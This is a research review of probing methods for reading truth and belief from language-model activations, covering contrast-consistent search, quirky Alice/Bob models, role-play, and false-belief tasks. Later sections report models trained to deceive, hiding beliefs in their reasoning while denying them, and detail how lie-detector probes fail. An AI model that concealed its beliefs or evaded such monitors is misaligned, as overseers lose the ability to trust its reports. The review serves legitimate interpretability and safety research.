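The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0. The confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0. Both terms are squares and can't be negative, so no probe can have a lower loss. The averaged answer is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h, so this probe answers every question according to h.

This result covers only probes with perfect scores, which real probes never reach. The second theorem extends it to every probe. We can make any probe give any set of answers by replacing both of its probabilities with one minus their value wherever it disagrees with those answers. In Noor's case, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term is still 0.01, but the answer has changed from yes to no. The original confidence term would change slightly, because it rewards probabilities near zero but not near one. Farquhar and colleagues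 regard this as a quirk and use a symmetrical version, min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)², which stays the same.

The theorems don't show that training would find such a probe. A linear probe can only use what the network represents along some direction in its activations, and most arbitrary functions probably aren't represented that way. But the loss can't be what makes training settle on truth. Likewise, a low loss is no evidence that a probe trained this way has found Noor's belief.

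### Bananas, sheds and Alice

To see what the probes find in practice, Farquhar and colleagues tested them on IMDb film reviews using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The task was to say whether a review was positive or negative, so the two texts in a pair ended with "positive" and "negative" instead of "Yes" and "No". They ran each method with 50 random seeds, which for contrast-consistent search meant 50 different starting points for the probe.

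They also tried two standard methods that don't use logical consistency. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the two texts of a pair differ most, and k-means sorts the differences into two groups. For comparison, they trained a probe with labels.

In the first experiment, a random half of the prompts ended with the word "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". Without these words, all the methods were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. With them, the accuracy of the unsupervised methods fell to 50%, which is chance. Principal component analysis and k-means had learned to distinguish the two added words instead, as had many of the contrast-consistent probes, some of them perfectly.

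This seems odd, because both texts in a pair end with the same word. A probe that only detected "Banana" would give them the same probability, and the consistency term would penalise it. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) suggests how the probe could still depend on the word. A network may represent a combination of two features along a separate direction. The value along one such direction could be high for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and low for the other two combinations. Normalisation removes the difference between "positive" and "negative" but leaves this combination, and a probe that reads it behaves exactly like the one in the first theorem.

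The second experiment replaced the random words with the opinion of Alice, whom the prompt introduced as an expert on the sentiment of film reviews whose answers everybody copies. The prompt then gave the review, followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and the question "What do you think?" The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's actual sentiment poorly. The result for contrast-consistent search was clearer than with the random words, where the probes had split into two groups. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat Alice's view about five times to get a similar result.

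The probe trained with labels could find the review's sentiment, so it was still in the activations, but Alice's opinion was more prominent. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explain well why prominence matters so much. They trained probes on Llama-2-7B with only one of the two terms in the loss. On five datasets where the full method worked well, the confidence term alone gave average accuracies between 81% and 100%, while the consistency term alone gave 60% to 70%. The confidence term favours whatever is prominent, because it pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. The consistency term, which expresses a fact about logic, contributes much less to the method's accuracy.

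In the third experiment, Alice never stated an opinion on the text in question. The task was to choose the topic of a short text from two options, and the prompt began with three examples of Alice's answers. She answered correctly except when the text was about a company, and the prompt explained that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "Company". When the final text was about a company, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the answer Alice would have given, though the probes did well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer even for companies. Laurito and colleagues later tried this experiment on three other models and couldn't reproduce the effect.

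### Alice's belief, or two matching words

Farquhar and colleagues write in a footnote that they don't know whether the probes in the second experiment found a variable for what Alice believes. The probes might instead register only whether "positive" or "negative" appears twice in the text, once in the sentence about Alice and once at the end.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because Alice agrees with the final word exactly when it repeats the word in the sentence about her. A perfect detector of her agreement and a perfect detector of repeated words would give the same output for every text in the dataset, so even perfect accuracy wouldn't show which explanation is right.

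Deciding between them would take texts where the two come apart. A researcher could train the probe on the original prompts and then, without retraining it, try it on new sentences about Alice. If the final word is "positive", the two kinds of probe should respond like this:

| Sentence about Alice | Probe for Alice's belief | Probe for repeated words |
|---|---|---|
| Alice thinks it is positive | high | high |
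| Alice thinks it is negative | low | low |
| Alice can tell that the reviewer loved the film | high | low |
| A friend told Alice it is positive, but she is sure the friend is wrong | low | high |

A probe that passed this test might still be tracking the attitude the text attributes to Alice, rather than something the model uses to predict her behaviour. A harder test is to intervene, as with Noor's belief, by changing the activations along the probe's direction. This should change how the model expects Alice to behave, but not the model's own judgement of the review.

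The experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice seems to avoid the problem, since it contains no stated opinion for the final answer to match. Its weakness is that the probes that agreed with Alice were predicting what she would say, not what she believed. According to the prompt, she knows that the text is about a company and says otherwise on purpose, so a probe that tracked her belief would have given the right answer. Predicting her statement isn't clearly a mistake, because the texts ended with the words "Alice says" and a choice, and it was true that she would say it. An objective that protects people's beliefs would need to distinguish what they believe from what they say, because Noor may give the café system a good rating for a shift that she thinks went badly.

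A later experiment partly avoids the word-matching problem. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a maths problem with a correct and an incorrect solution, and asked whether the first was better than the second. The prompt also included a professor's answer, which agreed with one of the two solutions at random. The final word was "True" or "False", so it couldn't repeat anything the professor had said. Most methods still lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy, whereas most lost less than five when the researchers instead changed the punctuation of one solution. The model could still have matched the professor's number to the same number in a solution, so this isn't proof of a belief either. The loss of accuracy also doesn't show how often the probes sided with the professor.

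### Removing the opinion

Laurito and colleagues tried to repair contrast-consistent search by changing the normalisation. Their method, *cluster normalisation*, works as follows:

1. Average the activations of the two texts in each pair.
2. Sort these averages into clusters of similar pairs.
3. Within each cluster, normalise the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately.
4. Train the probe on the result as before.

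Averaging the two texts cancels most of their differences, including which one is true, and keeps what they share, such as the word "Banana" or the sentence about Alice. The clusters therefore tend to separate bananas from sheds, and normalising within each cluster removes the combination of word and label that misled the earlier probes.

With random words added to the film reviews, this raised the average accuracy of contrast-consistent search on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77%. With Alice's opinion added, accuracy rose from 56% to 77%, compared with 85% for a probe trained with labels. The method based on principal components improved from 51% to 81% with random words, but only from 68% to 69% with Alice's opinion. Her opinion was also less of a distraction to begin with than Farquhar and colleagues had found. On Mistral-7B, only a few of the ordinary probes tracked her opinion, and most were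 close to chance.

Cluster normalisation hasn't held up well as a repair. When Canavan and colleagues applied it to the maths problems with the professor's answer, it didn't appreciably improve the results. Laurito and colleagues had been clear that it wouldn't separate what a model knows from what a simulated character knows. In a further experiment, they asked a model to judge difficult claims, with or without an introduction that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. The introduction raised the accuracy of the principal-component method from 66% to 79%, with or without cluster normalisation. Normalisation made no difference because the prompt had changed the quality of the knowledge itself and there was no distracting feature to remove.

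For someone who wants Alice's opinion, the clusters that this method discards are more interesting than the probe it produces, because they come from what the two texts share, including what the prompt says about her. But the word-matching problem applies here too, since two groups of prompts that differ in a single word will form two clusters whether or not the model represents anybody's belief.

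### Few beliefs or many

One reply is to accept that several features in a language model behave like truth, list them, and work out which is which. Burns took this view soon after the original paper. On this view, a very capable model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features, including whether a statement is true as far as the model can tell and what a human would say. A researcher could find one such feature, search for another that is uncorrelated with it, and continue until the list was complete.

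Burns suggested using questions that no human can answer to tell the model's own view from the human one. On these questions, the feature for what a human would say should be near 50%, while the feature for the model's own view should be far from 50%. Someone looking for the human belief could use the same test and keep the feature that is near 50%.

Farquhar and colleagues disagree about the number of features that are consistent in the way truth is. Language models can represent many features, and knowing what people believe helps predict what they write. A model trained on internet text would therefore benefit from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, famous people and followers of various superstitions. These beliefs would all have the same consistency as truth, so adding more logical requirements to the loss wouldn't exclude them. Farquhar and colleagues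 also point out that Fabien Roger had already built several probes that all had low loss and high accuracy.

Burns doubted that a model would routinely keep track of what one particular individual, such as Bill Gates, thinks about each statement unless the prompt raised it. If Burns is right, a representation of human belief should be easy to find, but it will probably represent what people in general believe. The list would then have no entry for Noor's belief, which the system would compute only when a task called for it.

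If Farquhar and colleagues are right, a model with information about Noor may well have a feature for her beliefs, but logical consistency won't distinguish it from many similar features. To find it, the researcher would need statements on which Noor's view differs from the truth, from her coworkers' views and from what people in general believe, and would need to know her view on each. The researcher would be collecting labels again, although Noor could supply these herself because they describe what she thinks.

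The experiments with Alice don't settle the dispute, because the prompt mentioned Alice, and Burns would expect a model to represent the views of anyone the prompt describes. To support Farquhar and colleagues' side, a probe would have to find the beliefs of someone the prompt didn't mention. The models tested were also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may be able to represent more people in more detail.

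Schouten and Bloem came closest to carrying out Burns's plan. They noticed that if you add the activations of the two texts in a pair, whatever is opposite in them cancels out. The sums should therefore vary much less than the separate activations along a direction that distinguishes the texts. Finding such directions is an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation in linear algebra, with an exact solution that doesn't depend on a random starting point. The calculation produces every direction at once, with a number for each that measures how strongly it contrasts the two texts.

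One direction stood out on film and product reviews, and two stood out on COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects. The stronger COPA direction tracked whether the suggested cause or effect was pleasant. For example, when a host served dinner, it separated guests who went hungry from guests who were gracious. The weaker one picked the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 ordinary contrast-consistent probes. For some other datasets, the numbers declined gradually, with no clear cutoff for how many directions to count.

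This improves on training a probe and hoping it finds the intended feature, but it gives Burns only limited support. The calculation lists what varies between the texts of one dataset, which may be a small part of what the model represents. Noor's belief would appear on the list only if the pairs happened to differ in whether she would agree with them. Schouten and Bloem also had to read examples to discover what their strongest direction meant. They had hoped to find separate directions for reading a feature and for changing it, but their method always gives the same direction for both. A direction's high place on the list therefore doesn't show that a researcher could use it to change a belief.

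Canavan and colleagues report two obstacles to the search. First, they took political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning, and prompted the model to judge accuracy. Nearly all the methods they tried, including probes trained with labels on an easier task, still agreed more with the political-leaning labels than with the accuracy labels, so prompting for a particular feature was not enough to find it. Second, they mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, and the methods gave about the same confidence on both. This is a problem for Burns's test, which requires one of the features to show clear uncertainty when people don't know the answer.

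Burns later worked on a method that searches for coherent labels instead of searching the activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes this algorithm, called Internal Coherence Maximization. A set of labels is coherent if the model can predict each label well from all the others and the labels don't contradict one another. The algorithm labels examples one at a time, and accepts or rejects each new label according to how it affects a coherence score. The researchers then train the model on these labels. On three tests, covering common misconceptions, maths and helpfulness, this did as well as training on the datasets' own labels and better than training on crowdworkers' labels.

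The method can fail to find what a particular person thinks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), the full paper on the algorithm, includes a test with pairs of poems. The researchers pretended to like only poems that mention the sun, and asked the model which poem in each pair was better without telling it about this preference. The algorithm did no better than guessing. It found labels that fitted the model's existing concept of a good poem, but nothing in the data pointed to one reader's taste. Noor's belief about the milk is just as particular to her. An unsupervised method would need some evidence about Noor, such as what she saw or said, to find what she believes.

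## Models that answer as a character while knowing better

Evidence about what somebody believes is easiest to get when researchers make up the beliefs themselves, as Alex Mallen and colleagues did in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models (trained finished models a little further) to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt, and to make a particular mistake when the name was "Bob". This is a different Alice from the one whose opinion misled contrast-consistent search. On addition problems, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob answers according to whether it is east of Greenwich. Because the mistakes follow a rule, the researchers knew both the true answer and Bob's answer to every question.

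The 96 "quirky" models were made from eight ordinary ones and 12 datasets. ELK researchers want to know whether the correct answer is still in the activations when the model answers as Bob. Someone looking for a human-belief variable would also want to know whether Bob's answer is there when the model answers as Alice.

### From Alice to Bob

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on prompts that mentioned Alice, using Alice's answers as labels. There, Alice's answer, the truth and the model's output all match, so a probe could learn to track any of them. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to prompts that mentioned Bob. A probe that tracked the truth would stay correct, while one that tracked the output would start making Bob's mistakes.

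The result depended on the layer. Probes on the middle layers mostly kept giving the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's. Early layers held little information of any kind. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer l that satisfied

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

on Alice's prompts. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The rule needs no examples of Bob, which matters because in practice nobody would know when a model had stopped tracking the truth.

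To measure success, they calculated how much of the gap between Bob's knowledge and Alice's a probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe scored 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap.

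The later layers still contain the correct answer. A probe trained on Bob's prompts with correct labels recovered it from the final layer almost as well as a probe could on Alice's prompts (0.862 against 0.867). The probes trained on Alice went wrong there because they tracked the model's output rather than the truth.

Transfer in the other direction matters more for finding a belief. Probes trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts also didn't simply follow the output when applied to Alice's prompts. This suggests that Bob's answers stay partly readable while the model answers as Alice. Mallen and colleagues also considered a "chameleon" hypothesis, in which the network represents only the truth, or a few typical characters, in every context and adjusts its output to suit the speaker. If that were right, the network would hold no belief of Bob's to find when he is absent.

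Mallen and colleagues don't expect this to hold for characters in general. The model's representations of Alice and Bob didn't have to compete for space with those of thousands of other people, and Mallen and colleagues think it implausible that in most contexts an ordinary model represents what Jennifer Aniston knows. Burns had similar doubts about Bill Gates.

The researchers also tried to change the model's answers by flipping its activations along each probe's direction. The direction between the average "true" and average "false" activations affected the output much more than the one found by logistic regression. But here too, the effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where that direction transferred best from Alice to Bob.

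Four of the 12 datasets contain questions like "Does Bob think that this city is in the northern hemisphere?" These questions are about Bob's beliefs, so his mistaken answer is correct. In the addition problems, Bob's name comes just before the answer, as if he were speaking. The best probe recovered about the same share of the truth in both formats (91% for hemispheres and 92% for addition). The fine-tuning required Bob's answers in both, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model was playing Bob or describing him.

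### Playing Darwin

Most role-play needs no special training, since a language model will answer as Charles Darwin when prompted to. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether answering in character changes what the model represents as true. They used Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, with ten historical figures and five generic characters such as a Renaissance adviser.

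The researchers compared false statements that Darwin would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, with false statements on similar topics that he would have rejected. A probe that tracks only truth should treat both kinds alike. The researchers trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and scaled its scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

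Prompting alone made Llama identify as the character every time. Truth scores fell for all kinds of statement, but for all 15 characters, they fell less for the character's own false beliefs than for other falsehoods. Role-play therefore affected the activations without making the false beliefs score as true.

The researchers compared three kinds of further training. One used a few hundred in-character answers. "Character training" was more thorough, and also trained the model on a written account of the character's outlook and on the character's reflections about itself. The third produced *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training on something harmful, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. On Llama, the results were:

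| Training | Rise in truth score of false claims | Defends them when challenged | Reasons from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the last row, unlike the others, the truth score is for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities, while the percentages cover a wider range of falsehoods. Still, character training made the model defend its false claims about as often as emergent misalignment did, but changed the truth score less than half as much. Judging only by how stubbornly a model argues would therefore give the wrong idea of what it represents as true. The model trained on in-character answers often withdrew a claim while continuing to speak as the character.

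The result most relevant to a belief variable is in an appendix. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to separate the falsehoods a character would accept from those the character would reject. It was right 95.2% of the time, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's (a cosine of −0.003, where 1 would mean the same direction). A probe can therefore read what a character would endorse separately from what is true.

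It is less clear whether this probe reads a *belief*. The accepted falsehoods are mostly superseded theories, while the rejected ones include invented facts and errors that people had already exposed, so the probe might have learned to recognize how outdated theories are worded. A better test would use a single sentence on which two characters disagree, such as "The Sun goes round the Earth", which Herodotus would presumably have accepted and Darwin would have rejected. If the probe's output changed with the character, the wording of the sentence couldn't be the reason.

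### When training leaves nothing to find

These comparisons assume that a model trained to say something false still represents the truth. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that it may not. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green might come to believe it, or might learn to give that reply without believing it. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

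The researchers then trained 13 models that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their final answer. Three detectors that don't read the reasoning had reached a median accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 (where 0.5 is chance) when a prompt told ordinary versions of the same models to lie. On the 13 trained models, these detectors scored 0.50 to 0.65. A judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. A probe fitted to one kind of mismatch between what a model believes and what it says may therefore miss another kind, even when the model is known to hold the belief.

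### Both answers under one prompt

Sturgeon and colleagues put their statements in the user's message, so the model didn't make the claims itself. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used false claims produced by the models. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B 15 characters to play, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. They wanted to know whether probes would recover the model's *default belief*, which they define as what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no reason to lie. They kept only questions on which the default belief was correct.

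At first, each true answer followed an assistant prompt and each false answer followed a character prompt. Most earlier probes scored an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama, but a probe could score this well just by detecting which prompt came before the answer. The researchers therefore put both true and false answers after the same character prompt, so that "You are a staunch flat-earther" might come before an answer that the Earth is round or one that it is flat.

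Several probes then failed badly. One, from Cooney and colleagues, reads the model's activations after the model is asked whether it has just lied. Its score fell from 0.901 to 0.328 on Llama and from a perfect score to 0.171 on Gemma 4. Scores this far below 0.5 mean the probe usually ranked the character's falsehood above the truth.

This doesn't prove that the probe had found the character's belief, because under a flat-earther prompt, "the Earth is flat" is also the more likely answer and the one that obeys the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues built separate tests for likelihood and obedience. In the obedience test, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting rule and a wrong answer followed it. On Llama, every earlier probe scored the wrong answer higher, except one that tended to give reversed readings throughout.

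The test for belief is the most useful one here. The model had to play a character who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and was told explicitly that its reply didn't have to match that belief. One of the earlier probes had been trained only on plain true and false statements, such as which country a city is in. On Gemma 4 it ranked the true answer above the character's every time, and on Gemma 3 it ranked the character's answer higher every time. The Gemma 3 probe may have found something close to a belief variable by accident. But the same training method produced a probe that tracked the truth on Gemma 4, so nobody could have predicted this from the probe's training data.

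Von Klinski and colleagues remedied this by adding examples in which truth and obedience conflict. A prompt might order the model to answer "No" to everything and then ask whether oxygen has the symbol O. The probe trained on both possible answers, with "Yes" labelled as true, even though the model assigned more than 99% of the probability to the wrong answer. With the subject matter unchanged, these examples raised Llama's score under the shared character prompt from 0.885 to 0.975, and its score on the obedience test from 0.105 to 1. The final probe, which added questions about chemical symbols, scored 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. It did worst on fictional characters, scoring only 0.693 for the wizard on Gemma 3.

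A similar remedy had already failed in a different setting. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) also worked with Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. Their probe for factual answers reversed when the prompt declared that it was "opposite day", so they added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data. They then replayed conversations in which a model gradually claims to be conscious, or describes itself as a god. The probe still worked on general science questions but reversed again on questions about the topic of the conversation. A science-fiction story, clearly presented as a story, had a much weaker effect.

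Some disagreement in the training data between what is true and what the model says is therefore not enough. Opposite day makes the two differ by a rule that applies to every question, whereas a long role-play changes only the answers that matter to the role. Von Klinski and colleagues tested single replies and left longer conversations to future work, so their probe may have the same weakness.

### After the user objects

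In the café, Noor might tell the system that it is wrong. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) studied what happens to a truth probe when a user does this. Tran trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its answer to a trivia question was correct. The user then asked again, agreed, suggested a wrong answer or supplied the right one, and Tran applied the probe to the model's second answer without retraining it.

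On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe separated correct first answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.848 on questions it had not trained on. After the user argued for a wrong answer, the AUROC fell to 0.649. The probe's output also rose by about 0.32, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the user merely asked again and the model kept its original wrong answer. Tran concludes that the probe follows the answer the model keeps.

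A likely explanation is that the model's correct first answers were also the ones it held most firmly, so the training data couldn't separate truth from persistence. Results from Llama-3-8B support this finding, but the effect did not hold up on new questions in four other models.

The model may also have retained the correct information. Tran asked Qwen how likely its current answer was to be true, and the ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well after the argument as before (0.862 against 0.852). When the user talked the model out of a correct answer, the rating fell by 0.845 on average. The model gave the user's answer while rating it as probably false, much as a quirky model does when it answers as Bob.

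The content of the user's message mattered more than its tone. When the user simply stated a wrong answer, 77 of 200 answers changed from right to wrong, compared with only 30 when the user combined a wrong answer with a challenge. Whenever the model kept the right answer, its view differed from the user's stated view, and the researcher knew both. Tran didn't try to read the user's view from the activations, but these conversations would be good for trying this. Word matching would again be a problem because the user's answer appears in the text.

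### The character and the listener

Suppose the café system speaks to staff as a cartoon cow who insists that all milk comes from cows. Noor, who still believes the pitcher holds oat milk, asks the cow what is in it. There are now three answers in play, and each should affect something different:

| Variable | Value | What should change if a researcher edits it |
|---|---|---|
| What the system knows | Almond milk | Predictions about the pitcher, such as who will have an allergic reaction |
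| What the cow believes | Cow's milk | The system's own reply |
| What Noor believes | Oat milk | What Noor says and serves next |

A probe for Noor's beliefs needs training stories in which she is sometimes wrong, but not always. If she were always wrong, a probe for yes-or-no claims could detect the truth and output the opposite. The training data therefore need both true and false claims, with some of each that Noor believes and some that she doesn't, all labelled by whether she believes them. The cow's opinion also has to vary independently.

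The quirky models and the role-play studies mostly involve variables like the cow's belief, which the role determines and the system needs to decide what to say. Noor's belief depends on what she has seen and heard, including what the system tells her. Showing her the almond milk carton should change her belief but not the cow's. A manipulation-blocking objective that protected the cow's belief would therefore not protect Noor's.

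Some of the models that Cooney and colleagues trained conceal an assumption about the user. For example, they assume that the user is a woman but deny having any idea of the user's gender when asked. Yet they use feminine endings when the user asks them to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. This test reveals a model's belief about the user, but a similar one would show whether a model tracks the user's own beliefs. A researcher could give the café system a task that depends on what Noor thinks is in the pitcher, without asking about her beliefs, and see whether the system takes her mistake into account.

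## How language models track a story character's false belief

Psychologists have long tested children with *false-belief tasks*, in which something changes while a character isn't looking and the child has to work out what the character now thinks. In the best-known version, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child says where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the box" has reported where the marble is rather than where Sally thinks it is.

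The story about Noor comes from BigToM, a collection of false-belief stories for testing language models. Each story has one ending in which the main character sees the change and another in which she doesn't. Two claims about the pitcher then give four cases, each with two labels:

| Does Noor see the swap? | Claim | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher holds almond milk | Yes | Yes |
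| Yes | The pitcher holds oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher holds almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher holds oat milk | No | Yes |

A probe that tracked only the truth would be right about Noor's belief in two of the four cases, which is no better than guessing. A probe that does much better is using some information about Noor.

### Reading both labels

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Its *attention heads* are components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. For stories like Noor's, Zhu and colleagues recorded the output of every attention head in Mistral-7B at the last token of the claim and fitted a separate probe for each label.

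Probes could detect whether the claim was true from many heads, and the best was right 97.8% of the time. Noor's belief was much harder to detect. Probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a small group in the middle layers did better, and the best reached 78.3%. It was nearly as accurate when the character's belief was false (76.2%) as when it was true (80.7%), so it wasn't just tracking the truth. Another kind of probe classified each example as one of the four cases, and the best was right 79.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

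*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended this to 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families. Probes could generally detect the truth from the first layers but the character's belief only from the middle ones. Accuracy rose with model size, and further training helped the smaller models most. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, so the original result didn't come from the probes alone. But the representation of the character's belief was fragile, and some changes to the prompt lowered accuracy even though they kept its meaning. One variation specified that the claim was about the end of the story, because Noor may accept a claim at the beginning and reject it by the end.

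Models that process video provide similar evidence. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses short films of two agents moving between three rooms on a grid, where closing a door blocks an agent's view. In LLaVA-Next-Video, probes succeeded on many attention heads from the middle layers to the last. However, the researchers counted a case as correct only if it combined the right point of view with the right conclusion about the agent's belief. Their probes therefore separate sound accounts of what an agent believes from unsound ones, but do not show where the model records the belief itself.

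### Shifting the activations

Zhu and colleagues also tried to change the models' answers. They chose the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their activations along the probes' directions while the model answered questions about what the character believed. They tested Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, with these results:

| Shift | Mistral, character sees the change | Mistral, character doesn't | Mistral, both right | DeepSeek, character sees the change | DeepSeek, character doesn't | DeepSeek, both right |
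|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| Away from "it is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 44% |
| Towards "she believes it and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The direction in the second row, which looks most like a belief variable, had little effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the much stronger signal for the truth may have masked its effect. The direction that worked best represents a *mistaken* belief, so it pushes the model towards treating the character as wrong. This improved the model's answers when she was wrong but made them worse when she was right. Mistral still improved overall, but in DeepSeek the shift mostly replaced one kind of error with another, and the model got both endings right about as often as before.

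A manipulation-blocking objective also needs the belief to affect what the model predicts the character will do, and the evidence for this is slightly better. Zhu and colleagues found directions using questions about belief, then applied them to questions about the character's next action. When the character hadn't seen the change, accuracy rose from 30% to 40% on Mistral and from 48% to 57% on DeepSeek.

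But a model can identify a character's false belief and still fail to predict what the character will do. In the same tests, GPT-3.5 identified the belief 69% of the time but predicted the resulting action only 19% of the time. GPT-4 scored 98% and 81%. Both models are now very old, and the gap shrank from 50 percentage points in GPT-3.5 to 17 in GPT-4. A researcher who only asks what Noor thinks would still miss this failure.

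### From a question to a drink

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the full process a model uses to get from the story to its answer, which the experiments above don't show. Most of the work was on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with further tests on Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B.

CausalToM is a set of simple stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither character knows what the other has done. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

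For the question about Carla, the model seems to work as follows:

1. It labels each character, container and drink by order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the cup is the second container, and coffee is the second drink. Prakash and colleagues call these labels *ordering identifiers*.
2. It copies the labels of each character and container to the drink that belongs with them. The activations at the word "coffee" now hold "second character" and "second container", along with the drink's own label, "second drink".
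3. When the question arrives, the model copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the last token. Attention heads match them with the labels at "coffee" and bring back "second drink". This is the *binding lookback*.
4. The last token now holds a label for the answer but not the answer. A second match, the *answer lookback*, finds the drink with that label and brings back the word "coffee".

In each lookback, the model has put one copy of a label, the *address*, where the information is and another, the *pointer*, where it will need the information. This makes sense because the model reads from left to right. It processes the story before it reaches the question, so it leaves labels that would help with many different questions.

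To test this account, the researchers used *interchange interventions*. They ran the model on two stories and replaced some of the activations in the first run with those from the second. In the most informative comparison, the second story introduces Carla and her cup first and has new drinks, so the answer is "tea". They also used other pairs of stories to test the earlier steps:

| What the researchers replaced | Layers where it worked best | Answer, instead of "coffee" |
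|---|---|---|
| The last token, after it has received the answer | After 56 | Tea |
| The last token, while it holds only the pointer | 34 to 52 | Beer |
| The labels at the two drinks, so that each has the other's | 33 to 38 | Beer |
| The characters and containers, with the drinks held fixed | 20 to 34 | Beer |

The first of these changed the answer in all 80 pairs of stories. In the second, the model answered "beer", which isn't the right answer for either story. The pointer from the second story means "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. If the activations had held the answer itself, the model would have said "tea".

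In the story about Bob and Carla, each character either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it. Nobody is mistaken, which is a weakness in a study of false belief. But Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, where characters like Noor hold false beliefs.

### When Bob can see Carla

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, Bob should believe that the cup contains coffee, although he didn't fill it. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this case with a third step, the *visibility lookback*. The model creates an identifier for the fact that one character can see the other. It keeps one copy at the sentence that states this fact and passes another to the tokens that follow. The model then matches the two copies to retrieve information about Carla, which it uses to work out what Bob believes.

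The researchers tested this by taking activations from a story in which one character could see the other and inserting them into a story in which that character couldn't. Replacing the activations at the visibility sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Replacing those at the question and answer had the same effect after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changed only when they made both replacements, because making just one left the address and the pointer mismatched. The researchers think the model retrieves Carla's ordering identifier, but they can't confirm this with a story that has only two characters.

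The model therefore seems to work out Bob's belief about the cup only when it reaches the question. But it has little chance to do so sooner in these stories, because the question comes straight after the sentences about visibility. The model also can't go back and revise its activations at the word "coffee", since information only flows forwards through the text. If the story went on for another page before the question, the model might work out Bob's belief along the way.

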